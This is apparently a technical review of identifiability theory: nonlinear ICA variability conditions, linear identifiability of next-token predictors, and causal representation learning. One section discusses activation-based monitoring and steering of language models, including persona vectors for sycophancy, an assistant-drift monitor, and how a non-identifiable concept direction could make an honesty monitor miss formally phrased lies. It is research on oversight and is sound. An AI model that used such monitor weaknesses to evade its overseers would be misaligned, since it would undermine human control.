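# Do Language Model Pretraining Corpora Meet the Data Diversity Conditions of Identifiability Proofs?

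## What identifiability means and why it depends on varied data

A statistical model is identifiable when no two settings of its unknown quantities produce the same distribution of observable data, so someone with unlimited data could in principle work out the true setting. Identifiability matters most for models with latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that the modeler assumes helped generate the data. Over the past decade, researchers have proved identifiability theorems for the representations that neural networks learn, including networks that predict text. Nearly all of these theorems assume that the data vary enough. Large language models learn from a pretraining corpus, a huge body of text mostly from the web. Nobody assembled that text to satisfy this assumption, and whether it does so anyway is an open question.

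Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give an example with coins. Someone who flips a biased coin often enough learns its probability of heads, because that probability is the long-run share of heads. A computer program could instead draw a number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and print "heads" whenever the number is zero or more. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A program with μ = 1 and σ = 2 prints heads about 69 percent of the time, and so does one with μ = 10 and σ = 20. No number of flips and no better estimation method can distinguish the two programs, because the model itself gives them the same probability of heads.

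### Latent variables and what counts as the same answer

A mixing function m turns latent variables s into observed data x, so that x = m(s). At a crowded party, for example, the speakers' voices are the latent variables, the recordings from a few microphones are the observed data, and the room's acoustics and the microphones' positions make up the mixing function. In text, the latent variables would include tense, sentiment or topic, and the mixing function is whatever turns a choice of these into a string of words. A latent variable that a person could name, such as tense, is a concept. The learner sees only x and must recover s without knowing m. When the latent variables are statistically independent, statisticians call this task independent component analysis, or ICA.

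Some of the remaining uncertainty is harmless. For example, no recording could determine which speaker is number one and which is number two, but the numbering doesn't matter. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) defines identifiability in a way that allows for such uncertainty. The definition starts with a class of models, each pairing a mixing function with a distribution for the latent variables, and an equivalence relation, which specifies which models count as the same. The class is identifiable up to that equivalence if any two of its models that produce the same data distribution are equivalent.

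Identifiability is easier to achieve when the rule allows more differences between models. Under linear identifiability, two models with the same data distribution may still differ by one invertible linear map of the whole representation, which can rotate, stretch and shear it. A single coordinate in one model may then be a blend of every coordinate in the other. Rigid identifiability, which *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) uses for the inner layers of networks, allows rotations, reflections and shifts but no stretching. Someone looking for concepts would want component-wise identifiability, where each latent variable in one model has a single counterpart in the other. The two variables may differ only in their place in the list and by a rescaling or some other one-variable transformation.

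### Rotations that nobody can detect

The simplest failure needs only two latent variables, s₁ and s₂, independent of each other and each with a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), so it depends on nothing but the distance from the origin. On a plot, the points form a round cloud. Now turn the axes through any angle θ and define

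y₁ = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ

y₂ = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ

Each new variable has variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. Their covariance is −cos θ sin θ + sin θ cos θ = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So y₁ and y₂ are also two independent standard Gaussians. A rival model that treats them as the latent variables, and whose mixing function first undoes the rotation, predicts exactly the same data. Suppose s₁ was sentiment and s₂ was formality. A rotation of 45 degrees gives the rival model one variable that is high for cheerful, formal texts and another that is high for gloomy, formal ones, and no amount of text can show that these are the wrong variables. Factor analysts have known this problem for decades as factor rotation.

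When the mixing function is linear, ICA is identifiable up to the order and scale of the components, provided that at most one of them is Gaussian. For example, two independent latent variables that spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees produces a diamond, in which the value of one coordinate limits the range of the other. The coordinates are no longer independent, so the rotation is detectable.

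That solution no longer works when the mixing function can be nonlinear. Darmois gave the essential construction in 1952. For example, each person's weight can be replaced with a percentile, the share of people of the same height who weigh less. These percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height. Height and weight percentile therefore qualify as two independent components behind the data. But so do weight and the percentile of height among people of the same weight, and applying the construction to any smooth, reversible transformation of height and weight also gives a qualifying pair. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions without limits on the mixing function; their 1999 journal article is the usual reference.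 *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes what it calls the "absurd case", in which any observed variable could be taken for one of the hidden components if independence were the only criterion.

Knowing the exact shape of the latent distributions would not help either. Gresele and colleagues describe how to transform each latent variable into a Gaussian, rotate the variables together, and then reverse the individual transformations. The evenly filled square stays evenly filled, but each new variable is a mixture of the original ones. Independence is therefore never enough to identify the latent variables when all the data come from one unchanging distribution.

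### What a second setting adds

A change in the distribution of the latent variables does help if the mixing function stays the same. If the two Gaussians also appear in a second dataset, where s₁ has variance 4 and s₂ still has variance 1, the covariance of the rival's variables there is −4 sin θ cos θ + sin θ cos θ, or −3 sin θ cos θ. This is zero only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees. Requiring independence in both datasets therefore rules out every other rotation, leaving only swaps of the two variables and changes of sign. In the example, sentiment varied more in the second source and formality did not, which was enough to tell them apart.

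Not every change helps, though. If both variances had risen to 4, the covariance would have stayed at zero for every angle, and the second setting would have added no information about the angle, no matter how many documents it held.

The idea carries over to nonlinear mixing, but it requires more settings. A table of weight percentiles from one country will not generally yield evenly spread percentiles in another country where people of a given height weigh differently, so a spurious component that fits one country is likely to fail in the other. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain informally that each additional setting multiplies the independence constraints a candidate must meet. An auxiliary variable is an observed quantity that marks the setting, such as a country or a stretch of time. Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues (2021) note in *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with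 Structured Nonlinear ICA* that in a sequence it can even be the preceding observations. The variability condition formally requires the latent distributions to shift in enough linearly independent ways.

A set of arrows is linearly independent if none of them can be made by stretching and adding the others. Arrows pointing east and north are independent, but a third arrow pointing northeast is a combination of those two. The rank of a set is the largest number of independent arrows in it, which here is two. A million arrows that all lie flat on a page still have rank two at most. The size of a corpus is therefore a poor guide to whether it varies enough, because billions of documents could repeat the same few shifts.

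### Next-token predictors

A language model of the usual kind is a next-token predictor. It takes a context x, the text so far, and assigns a probability to every token y (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The network computes a vector f(x) for the context, called the embedding, and stores a vector g(y) for each token, called the unembedding. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing gives the dot product f(x)·g(y), which is the token's score. The softmax function then converts scores into probabilities:

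p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), with the sum running over all tokens y′

With a vocabulary of two tokens and scores of 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. Scores of 7 and 5 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) shows that decoder-only transformers, the architecture of the GPT models, fit this form.

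Such a model's weights are not unique, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) points this out and studies f and g instead. Predictions do not determine f and g uniquely either. Doubling every embedding and halving every unembedding leaves each score the same, and more generally, a matching change to g cancels any invertible linear map of f. Predictions alone can therefore give at most linear identifiability. Roeder and colleagues proved that they give it under a diversity condition, which in its current form requires the embeddings, and the differences between unembeddings, to span the whole representation space. The arrows on the page show why some such condition is necessary. If all the differences between unembeddings lay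 flat on the page, the part of f(x) perpendicular to the page would not affect any prediction, and two models with identical predictions could differ arbitrarily in that part.

### Agreement between models and recovery of concepts

That theorem shows that if two models make the same predictions, a matrix maps one model's representation onto the other's. It involves no concepts, so it does not establish whether either representation matches the tense, sentiment or topic behind the text. Nelson and colleagues call agreement across training runs "statistical" identifiability and a match with some unobserved ground truth "structural" identifiability.

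If two models each match the true concepts up to a linear map, they also match each other up to a linear map. But two models can agree exactly without recovering the concepts, as when both represent the 45-degree blend of sentiment and formality. Anyone with two trained models can check how well they agree, whereas a claim of recovery always depends on some assumption about how the text was generated. For example, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that discrete concepts generate both the context and the next token. From this and several further conditions, they derive that the embedding is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts given the context.

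The theorem about agreement applies only to models with exactly equal predictions, which separately trained models never quite have. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models whose predictions are close, by the standard measure of distance between distributions, but whose representations are very different.

### Why a concept's place inside a model matters

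Much current work on monitoring and controlling language models treats a concept as a direction in the space of a model's internal activations. *Persona vectors* describes directions for traits such as sycophancy and a propensity to hallucinate, and uses them to track and change a model's behavior. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* ties assistant-like behavior to a single direction in several open-weights models, monitors drift along it, and caps the activity to prevent that drift. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that monitors that inspect activations directly become more urgent as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

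All of this assumes that the concept has a definite place in the model. If it does not, a monitor for honesty might be measuring a blend of honesty and formality, and would flag true statements phrased casually and miss lies phrased formally. Linear identifiability partly addresses this problem. If a linear readout of a concept works in one model, an exact counterpart works in any linearly equivalent model. But the equivalence does not preserve angles between directions or single out one axis as the concept itself.

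Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the presupposition is false for steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to shift its output. They tested two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on five traits, including formality and truthfulness. For each trait, they averaged the difference in activations over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, added random perturbations at right angles to the resulting vector, and had classifiers score the outputs. Trait scores differed by an average of 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, below the 0.2 that they treat as negligible. For sentiment in Llama, a vector from a different extraction method was at about 123 degrees to the original, but the scores differed by only 0.19.

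The result is suggestive but not conclusive. A small difference between two steered outputs is strong evidence only if each vector substantially changes the output by itself, because two vectors with little effect would also produce similar outputs. The proof relies on directions that, to a first approximation, do not affect the output. These directions can vary between prompts, so a perturbation that has no effect on one prompt's output may change another's.

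The steering experiments and the theorems also concern different layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered at the middle of the network, which is standard practice, while the theorems about f and g cover only the last representations before the softmax. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) states this restriction for its own analysis. Nelson and colleagues extend a looser form of agreement to earlier layers, provided the layers above them do not distort distances much, but they concede that this condition is hard to test empirically.

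## The variability condition in nonlinear independent component analysis

In the sentiment and formality example, one extra dataset ruled out every wrong rotation, but rotations were the only alternatives we considered. Nonlinear mixing allows many more, including every smooth, reversible way of blending the latent variables. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2019) gives a condition on the data that rules out all of them at once.

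### The model and the condition

The model has n latent variables, which the ICA literature calls sources, and equally many observed variables, with x = m(s). The mixing function m can be any function that is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse. The learner also observes an auxiliary variable u. Within each setting, meaning at each fixed value of u, the sources are independent, so the log of their joint density is a sum:

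log p(s | u) = q₁(s₁, u) + … + qₙ(sₙ, u)

Each qᵢ is the log density of one source in that setting. These densities may change with u, but m must stay the same. The sources need not be independent across the whole dataset. For example, sentiment and formality could both be higher in book reviews than in forum posts, as long as they are independent of each other within each group.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner also allow u to be a class label, but the label must carry information that x does not. Suppose x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and u = x₁. For a fixed u, s₁ = u − s₂, so each source determines the other and they are no longer independent given u. A topic label computed from the text itself is a doubtful choice of u for the same reason.

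The condition concerns the slope and curvature of each log density. For a point s and a setting u, these form a vector with 2n entries:

w(s, u) = (q₁′(s₁, u), …, qₙ′(sₙ, u), q₁″(s₁, u), …, qₙ″(sₙ, u))

The variability condition holds if, for every s, there are 2n + 1 values of u, u₀, …, u₂ₙ, such that the 2n differences w(s, u₁) − w(s, u₀), …, w(s, u₂ₙ) − w(s, u₀) are linearly independent. So u must take at least five values for two sources and at least 2,001 for a thousand. The model is component-wise identifiable under this condition. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner call it the only assumption in their list that is not weak or natural.

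### Why 2n independent differences are enough

Suppose a rival model predicts the same data in every setting, and its latent variables y₁, …, yₙ are also independent given u. Both mixing functions are invertible, so each true source is a function of the rival's variables, sᵢ = vᵢ(y). The proof has to show that each vᵢ depends on only one of the y's.

Writing q̃ᵢ for the rival's log densities, the two models agree on the data when

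q̃₁(y₁, u) + … + q̃ₙ(yₙ, u) = q₁(v₁(y), u) + … + qₙ(vₙ(y), u) + c(y)

The term c(y) accounts for how much v stretches or compresses volume. It does not depend on u, because neither mixing function does.

Now differentiate both sides with respect to yⱼ and then with respect to a different variable yₖ. Each term on the left contains only one of the y's, so the left side becomes zero. On the right, the chain rule gives

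0 = Σᵢ (qᵢ″ aᵢ + qᵢ′ bᵢ) + ∂²c/∂yⱼ∂yₖ

Here aᵢ is the product of the first derivatives, (∂vᵢ/∂yⱼ)(∂vᵢ/∂yₖ), and bᵢ is the mixed second derivative, ∂²vᵢ/∂yⱼ∂yₖ. Each setting gives one such equation. Subtracting the equation for u₀ from the others removes the last term and leaves 2n equations in 2n unknowns, an aᵢ and a bᵢ for each source. The coefficients are the entries of the difference vectors. If those vectors are linearly independent, every aᵢ and bᵢ must be zero.

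Because aᵢ is zero for every pair j and k, each source has a nonzero derivative with respect to at most one of the rival's variables at any given point. Invertibility means that each source has exactly one such variable, and that no two sources share one. This variable is the same at every point, because the derivatives are continuous and would all have to be zero where it changed, which invertibility rules out. So each source is a function of a single yⱼ.

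Both sets of unknowns matter. For a rotation, every bᵢ is already zero because v is linear, and only the aᵢ reveal the blending.

### When the distributions have a simple form

The general condition assumes almost nothing about the shape of the distributions. A different count applies when each source follows an exponential family, a class of distributions with log densities of the form

log p(sᵢ | u) = rᵢ(sᵢ) + λᵢ₁(u) tᵢ₁(sᵢ) + … + λᵢₖ(u) tᵢₖ(sᵢ) − log Zᵢ(u)

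The functions t, called sufficient statistics, are the same in every setting. Only the k weights λ change between settings, and Z adjusts to keep the total probability at one. For a Gaussian with mean zero, k is 1, the statistic is s², and the weight is −½ times the precision (one divided by the variance).

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, require nk + 1 values of u for which the nk differences between the full lists of weights are linearly independent. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for k = 1 in their review. Write down the log density of a data point under two models that fit equally well, and subtract the equation for the reference setting. The terms rᵢ and the volume terms disappear. What remains equates a weighted sum of the true statistics with a weighted sum of the rival's, plus a constant. With enough independent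 settings, these equations can be solved for the true statistics:

t(s) = A t̃(y) + constant

where A is an unknown matrix. By itself, then, the nk + 1 condition gives linear identifiability of the statistics, and separating the sources takes a further argument. A correction to the paper also withdrew its claim to cover discrete observations, which matters for text because tokens are discrete.

### Two Gaussian sources in three settings

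Let two sources have mean zero and precisions (1, 1) in the first setting, (4, 1) in the second and (1, 4) in the third. Here nk + 1 is 3, and the precisions in the second and third settings differ from those in the first by (3, 0) and (0, 3), which are linearly independent.

The data reveal the sources through density ratios. For any observation x, the volume terms cancel, and

log p(x | u₁) − log p(x | u₀) = log 2 − 1.5 s₁²

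An observation with s₁ = 0 is twice as probable in the second setting as in the first, while one with s₁ = 2 is about 1/200 as probable. Anyone who can estimate this ratio of probabilities can calculate s₁², and can use the third setting to calculate s₂² in the same way.

But a learner doesn't know the precisions in advance, so it can't tell immediately whether a log ratio depends on one squared source or on a blend of both. This is the ambiguity in the matrix A. For Gaussian sources, a geometric argument resolves it. The possible values of (s₁², s₂²) fill the quadrant where both coordinates are zero or more, and so do the rival's squares. A linear map with a shift that carries this quadrant onto itself must send the corner to the corner and the edges to the edges, so it can only rescale the axes or swap them. Khemakhem and colleagues proved a similar general result for single statistics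 that, like s², both fall and rise.

If the precisions are instead (1, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 4), there are still three settings, but the differences from the first are (1, 1) and (3, 3), which have rank one. The log ratios are then log 2 − 0.5(s₁² + s₂²) and log 4 − 1.5(s₁² + s₂²), which depend only on the distance from the origin. Rotation does not change that distance, so every rotation fits all three settings.

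### Changes in variance and changes in mean

The first set of precisions identifies the sources but fails the general 2n + 1 condition, and adding settings of the same kind would not help. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the precisions, the vector of slopes and curvatures is

w = −(τ₁s₁, τ₂s₂, τ₁, τ₂)

Every difference is a combination of (s₁, 0, 1, 0) and (0, s₂, 0, 1), so the rank never exceeds two, but the general condition requires four. A change in precision changes a source's slope and curvature together, so the proof's equations determine only the sum aᵢ + sᵢbᵢ, not aᵢ and bᵢ separately. That sum is half the mixed derivative of sᵢ². Setting it to zero makes sᵢ² a sum of functions of one variable each. The assumption that the rival is also Gaussian then completes the proof.

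Both conditions are sufficient, but the general one is not necessary, so the sources may still be identifiable when data fail it. Proving that they are unidentifiable requires a different solution that also fits the data, such as the rotations when the precisions are equal.

Changes in the mean are less informative. Suppose that sentiment and formality are Gaussian and always have variance 1, while their means shift from website to website in every direction. The nk + 1 condition holds, but any rotation of the two sources still fits the data if their means are rotated too. Khemakhem and colleagues show that changing only the means of Gaussian sources leaves them unidentified. Linear ICA could remove the rotation only if, across the whole dataset, the sources were also independent and at most one of them was Gaussian.

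| What changes between settings | 2n + 1 condition | nk + 1 condition | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian means only | cannot hold | can hold | the sources, up to a linear map |
| Gaussian variances only | cannot hold | can hold | the square of each source, up to scale |
| Means and variances | can hold | can hold | each source separately |

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner exclude the last row in a remark as too simple, but it meets their own criterion, which requires that the statistics' pairs of first and second derivatives not be proportional. The statistics are s and s², and their pairs, (1, 0) and (2s, 2), are not proportional.

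The squares in the second row lose information, because a feature equal to the square of sentiment has the same value for a rave review and an equally harsh one. Requiring the learned map to be smooth and invertible restores the distinction, leaving only the overall sign unknown.

### Learning the sources by classification

The density ratios also explain how a network could learn the sources. Time-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced in 2016, cuts a time series into segments and trains a network to tell which segment each data point came from. To do this well, the network must compute the log odds between segments, which for exponential families are weighted sums of the sufficient statistics. The last hidden layer therefore contains the statistics up to a linear map, and linear ICA can then separate them.

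Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner's generalized contrastive learning replaces the segment with any auxiliary variable u. It trains a network to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs with u shuffled. The network's score must be a sum of terms, each combining u with one learned feature hᵢ(x). With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the score equals log p(x | u) − log p(x). The proof then continues as above, and under the general condition each hᵢ is an invertible function of one source.

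Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner tested the method on five simulated sources with 65,536 data points, mixed by a random three-layer network. It performed about as well as time-contrastive learning. The simulation was meant to illustrate the general theorem, but the sources were Laplace variables (sharply peaked, with heavy tails) whose scale changed with position. These variables form an exponential family with the single statistic |s|, so by the paper's own results they cannot satisfy the 2n + 1 condition. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the exponential-family result than for the general theorem.

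### What the conditions count

Both conditions count independent directions of change, not documents or settings, and a single cause can produce more than one direction. Suppose one factor, such as how strictly a site edits its text, takes the values 1, 2 and 3, and the first source's precision equals this factor while the second's equals its square. The precisions are then (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), and the differences from the first setting, (1, 3) and (2, 8), are independent. One cause is enough here because the two sources respond to it differently. Estimating the rank therefore requires knowing how the distributions change across settings, not just what makes the settings different. A related question arises in causal representation learning, where the settings are called environments and the latent variables may also influence one another.

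The same algebra appears in work on images. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) imposes a "sufficient nonlinearity" condition on the function that turns latent variables into an image, with pixel position in the role of u. An image with far more than 2n pixels is more likely to supply 2n independent vectors, but this is not guaranteed, since pixels can duplicate one another just as settings can.

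### Nearly dependent settings and limited data

A small change in the precisions can break exact linear dependence. Changing them from (1, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 4) to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 4.1) gives a rank of two, so the sources become identifiable with unlimited data, but they remain hard to identify with limited data. In a rival solution that rotates the sources by 45 degrees, the two variables have a correlation of only about 0.012 in the third setting and zero in the others. Even if everything except the rotation were known, it would take about 26,000 observations from the third setting for this correlation to be two standard errors from zero. In the setting with precisions (4, 1), the same rotation produces a correlation of 0.6, which about a dozen observations would reveal.

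*On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Lyu and Fu, 2022) derives an error bound that includes this effect. The bound depends on the smallest singular value of a matrix formed from the 2n difference vectors. This value is zero when the vectors are dependent and small when they nearly are. The bound on the squared error is inversely proportional to the square of this value and, if the network can represent the correct answer exactly, to the fourth root of the number of samples. Halving the singular value therefore quadruples the bound, and bringing the bound back down would take 256 times as much data. Since this is an upper bound, actual learning may be much less sensitive.

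Lyu and Fu measure error by the size of the mixed derivatives bᵢ, and they argue that the sources are separated when all the bᵢ are zero. But the bᵢ are also zero for a rotation, which can mix the sources. A small error by this measure alone would therefore not rule out a blend of sentiment and formality, although the equations in their proof also contain other unknowns.

The first simulation used two sources in five time frames, the minimum for the general condition. Each source was a product of Gaussian and Laplace variables, to keep its distribution from being too simple. With 5,000 or 10,000 samples, recovery improved as the hidden layers grew from 4 to 64 units and eventually declined in wider networks. The experiment varied network width and sample size but not how close the settings were to being dependent, so support for the near-dependence penalty comes from the proof.

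*Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Jiang, 2026) measures diversity by Δ, the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between any two settings. It derives a required sample size proportional to d/(ε²Δ), where d is the number of sources and ε is one minus the average correlation between recovered and true sources. Jiang treats a positive Δ as the identifiability condition of Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, but a positive Δ shows only that the settings are distinct, not that their changes are independent. For example, if two sources have precisions (1, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 4) in three settings, Δ is about 0.19, yet a 45-degree rotation of the sources fits the data perfectly and has an error ε of about 0.29 at any sample size.

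Jiang's experiments do not establish the formula either. The error should fall with the square root of the sample size, so going from 500 to 10,000 samples should cut it by 78 percent. The fitted trend in the best training configuration implies a cut of about 0.4 percent. Jiang attributes this to the difficulty of optimizing neural networks, but the experiment had too few settings. Its five settings allow at most four independent differences, while ten sources require ten even under the exponential-family condition with k = 1. The reported errors are also inconsistent. With ten sources, 5,000 samples and Δ = 1, one experiment gives an error of 0.10 and another gives between 0.53 and 0.65.

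### Restricting the mixing function instead

If the settings do not vary enough, assumptions about the mixing function can make up for the missing variation. The main alternative is sparsity, where each source affects only some of the observed variables. In *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022) used sparsity to prove component-wise identifiability without any auxiliary variable. Their structural condition is that, for every source, some set of observed variables has only that source in common.

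For example, let x₁ depend on s₁ and s₂, x₂ on s₂ and s₃, and x₃ on s₃ and s₁. Then x₁ and x₂ share only s₂, x₂ and x₃ share only s₃, and x₃ and x₁ share only s₁. There are six links between sources and observations, whereas blending the sources would typically make every observation depend on all three, giving nine. A learner that fits the data with as few links as possible therefore tends to reject the blend. This argument holds even for Gaussian sources with linear mixing, where independence alone cannot exclude a rotation.

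In exchange, Zheng and colleagues assume that the sources are independent across the whole dataset, which the auxiliary-variable model does not require. Their main theorem also assumes that there are as many observed variables as sources, and that the learner finds a solution with no more links than the true one. It still requires a form of variability, because the derivatives of the mixing function must differ enough from point to point to span every direction that the links allow. Zheng and colleagues expect this to hold almost always.

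The structural condition is hard to meet when a source has broad effects. If one source influenced every observed variable, it would belong to every shared set, and no other source could be isolated. In text, a document's language or level of formality might have such an influence. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to sparsity in *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning*, and observe that collecting enough settings is also often difficult.

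The assumptions of sparse links and varied settings can be combined. If the links separate out a group of g sources, because the group affects one set of observations and not another, then 2g + 1 sufficiently varied settings identify each source in the group. Ten sources with no sparsity require the usual 21 settings, but if the largest such group has three sources, seven can be enough. With too few settings for a group, the data may still determine the group as a block without separating its members. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) describes a similar progression from blocks to single sources as a learner encounters more distributions.

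Other restrictions concern the geometry of the mixing function. Some are too strong to be useful. For example, Hyvärinen and colleagues note in their review that a smooth function whose matrix of derivatives is orthogonal everywhere must be linear, apart from a constant shift. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) instead allows a linear mixture with a small nonlinear disturbance, and shows that the guarantees of linear ICA return as the disturbance shrinks to zero. These guarantees still depend on non-Gaussian sources. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) does not require auxiliary variables, independence or sparsity. Its method favors solutions in which the latent variables influence the observations as differently as possible, and its proof requires the true mixing function to have enough of this diversity.

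## What causal representation learning asks of environments and interventions

Nonlinear ICA requires the latent variables to be independent within each setting. Text probably violates this. For example, technical subjects call for formal writing, so how technical and how formal a document is will be related even among documents from one source. Causal representation learning allows latent variables to cause one another. It tries to recover both the variables and a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the ones it directly affects.

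### Mechanisms in place of independence

The standard model makes each latent variable a function of its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and some noise:

zᵢ = fᵢ(parents of zᵢ, εᵢ)

A variable's mechanism is its distribution given its parents. Environments may differ in their mechanisms, but they share the graph and the mixing function.

Unless the latent variables are assumed to be independent, data from a single environment rules out few alternative models. Any joint density, whatever its variables, factors as p(z₁) p(z₂ | z₁) p(z₃ | z₁, z₂) and so on. So if the true latent variables are mixed by any smooth, invertible function, the resulting variables also have a causal graph and fit the data exactly. Differences between the models appear only when mechanisms change, because the mixed variables may need a more complicated explanation of the change than the true ones.

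Suppose z₁ measures how technical a text is, with variance 1, and formality is z₂ = z₁ + ε, where ε also has variance 1. In a second environment, the variance of ε rises to 4, so only the mechanism for formality changes. A rival model reverses the arrow, so that formality causes technicality. In this model, the variance of formality rises from 2 to 5, and the slope that predicts technicality from formality falls from 1/2 to 1/5. Both mechanisms change, so a learner that selects the model with the fewest changed mechanisms will reject this one.

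Another rival keeps z₁ but replaces formality with z₁ + z₂, which equals 2z₁ + ε. It survives because again only the second mechanism changes, so the learner can't tell formality from a blend of formality and technicality. The change here is a soft intervention, which alters a mechanism but leaves the parents' influence in place. A hard intervention removes that influence, as if an editor rewrote every text to a level of formality drawn at random. Formality would then be independent of technicality but the blend would not, so a learner who knew the intervention was hard could rule out the blend.

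### One mechanism at a time, or many at once

The simplest requirement is a separate intervention on each latent variable. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) describes a method by Buchholz and colleagues that has this requirement. The method allows nonlinear mixing but assumes linear causal effects and Gaussian noise. It needs n + 1 datasets for n latent variables, one for each intervention and one with no intervention.

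Outside a laboratory, several mechanisms usually change together, and nobody knows which. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) study such environments in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*. The interventions can be soft or hard, can affect several variables at once, and need not have known targets. Allowing such general interventions requires more environments.

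An earlier result by Zhang and colleagues, which Ng and colleagues build on, requires at least 2n + E + 1 environments for n variables. E is the number of links in an undirected version of the graph that also joins any two variables that share an effect. With no links, the requirement is the familiar 2n + 1. Each link adds one environment because the log density no longer splits into separate terms for the two linked variables, which adds an unknown that the proof must eliminate. Linking every pair of ten variables raises the total from 21 to 66.

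The undirected links do not show which variable is the cause. To find the directions, Ng and colleagues use third derivatives of the log density. If the noise is Gaussian and additive, the log density is quadratic in any variable that has no effects of its own, so certain third derivatives are zero. A learner can use this to find the last variable in the causal order, set it aside and repeat. For a chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃, their formula requires 14 environments, compared with nine for the undirected links alone. The causal effects can't all be linear in every environment, because then these third derivatives would be zero for every variable and the learner couldn't tell which one comes last.

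Even then, a variable may stay mixed with any parent that also directly causes everything the variable causes. In the chain, z₁ and z₂ are each recovered separately, but z₃ has no effects, so it may be mixed with its parent z₂. This is the same ambiguity as in the formality example. The simulations showed the expected pattern, but they used only three latent variables.

### Sparse effects of actions

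Fewer environments can be enough if each change affects only a few latent variables. In *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that observes both data and actions, such as a video of a robot and the commands sent to it. The latent variables may depend on the actions and on the past, but not on one another at the same moment. Among the models that fit the data, the learner chooses one with the fewest links from actions to latent variables.

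Which variables can stay mixed depends on which actions affect them. The learned version of one variable can contain another only if every action that affects the first also affects the second. Suppose action a₁ affects z₁ and z₂, a₂ affects z₁ and z₃, and a₃ affects z₂ and z₃. For any two of these variables, each is affected by an action that does not affect the other, so this pattern allows all three to be separated.

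The actions must also satisfy a condition that Lachapelle and colleagues call sufficient influence. An action that affects two latent variables must push them in two linearly independent directions under different circumstances. In an example that meets the condition, the latent variables are independent Gaussians with fixed variances, and a₁ shifts the mean of z₁ by a₁ and the mean of z₂ by a₁². A small increase in a₁ then pushes (z₁, z₂) in the direction (1, 0) when a₁ is 0 and in the direction (1, 2) when a₁ is 1. The other two actions work similarly. If both shifts were linear in a₁, every increase would push in the same direction, and the condition would fail.

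A short calculation shows that the linear case can be truly ambiguous. Let each action add its value to the means of both variables it affects, and define

y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

y₂ = (z₁ − z₂ + 2z₃)/√6

y₃ = (−z₁ + z₂ + z₃)/√3

This is a rotation, so the new variables are also independent Gaussians. Their means are (2a₁ + a₂ + a₃)/√2, (3a₂ + a₃)/√6 and 2a₃/√3. This gives six links between actions and variables, as many as in the true model, so a learner that prefers fewer links can't tell the two models apart. With the squared shifts, the same rotation would need nine links, and the learner would reject it. In ordinary nonlinear ICA, changes in the means of Gaussian variables identify the variables only up to a linear map. Such changes are enough here because the actions' effects are sparse and nonlinear.

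Sparsity also lowers the number of environments needed when they come from interventions. Suppose ten Gaussian variables are independent in each environment, and one intervention on each variable changes its mean and variance. With the baseline, this makes 11 environments. The exponential-family condition needs 21, because two statistics per variable change, but the sparsity condition holds with 11. The sparsity condition would fail for a single intervention on two variables in data without a time dimension, because comparing it with the baseline gives only one direction of change. Lachapelle and colleagues suggest using either several interventions known to share the same targets or data in which the effect of an intervention depends on the past.

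### Recovering chosen concepts only

All these counts grow with the number of latent variables, which for text could be enormous. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by recovering only the concepts of interest. It represents an elementary concept, such as sentiment, as a direction a in the latent space. The concept has the value b in texts whose latent vector z satisfies a·z = b. These vectors form an affine subspace, a flat set like a line or plane that need not pass through the origin. A compound concept fixes several such values at once.

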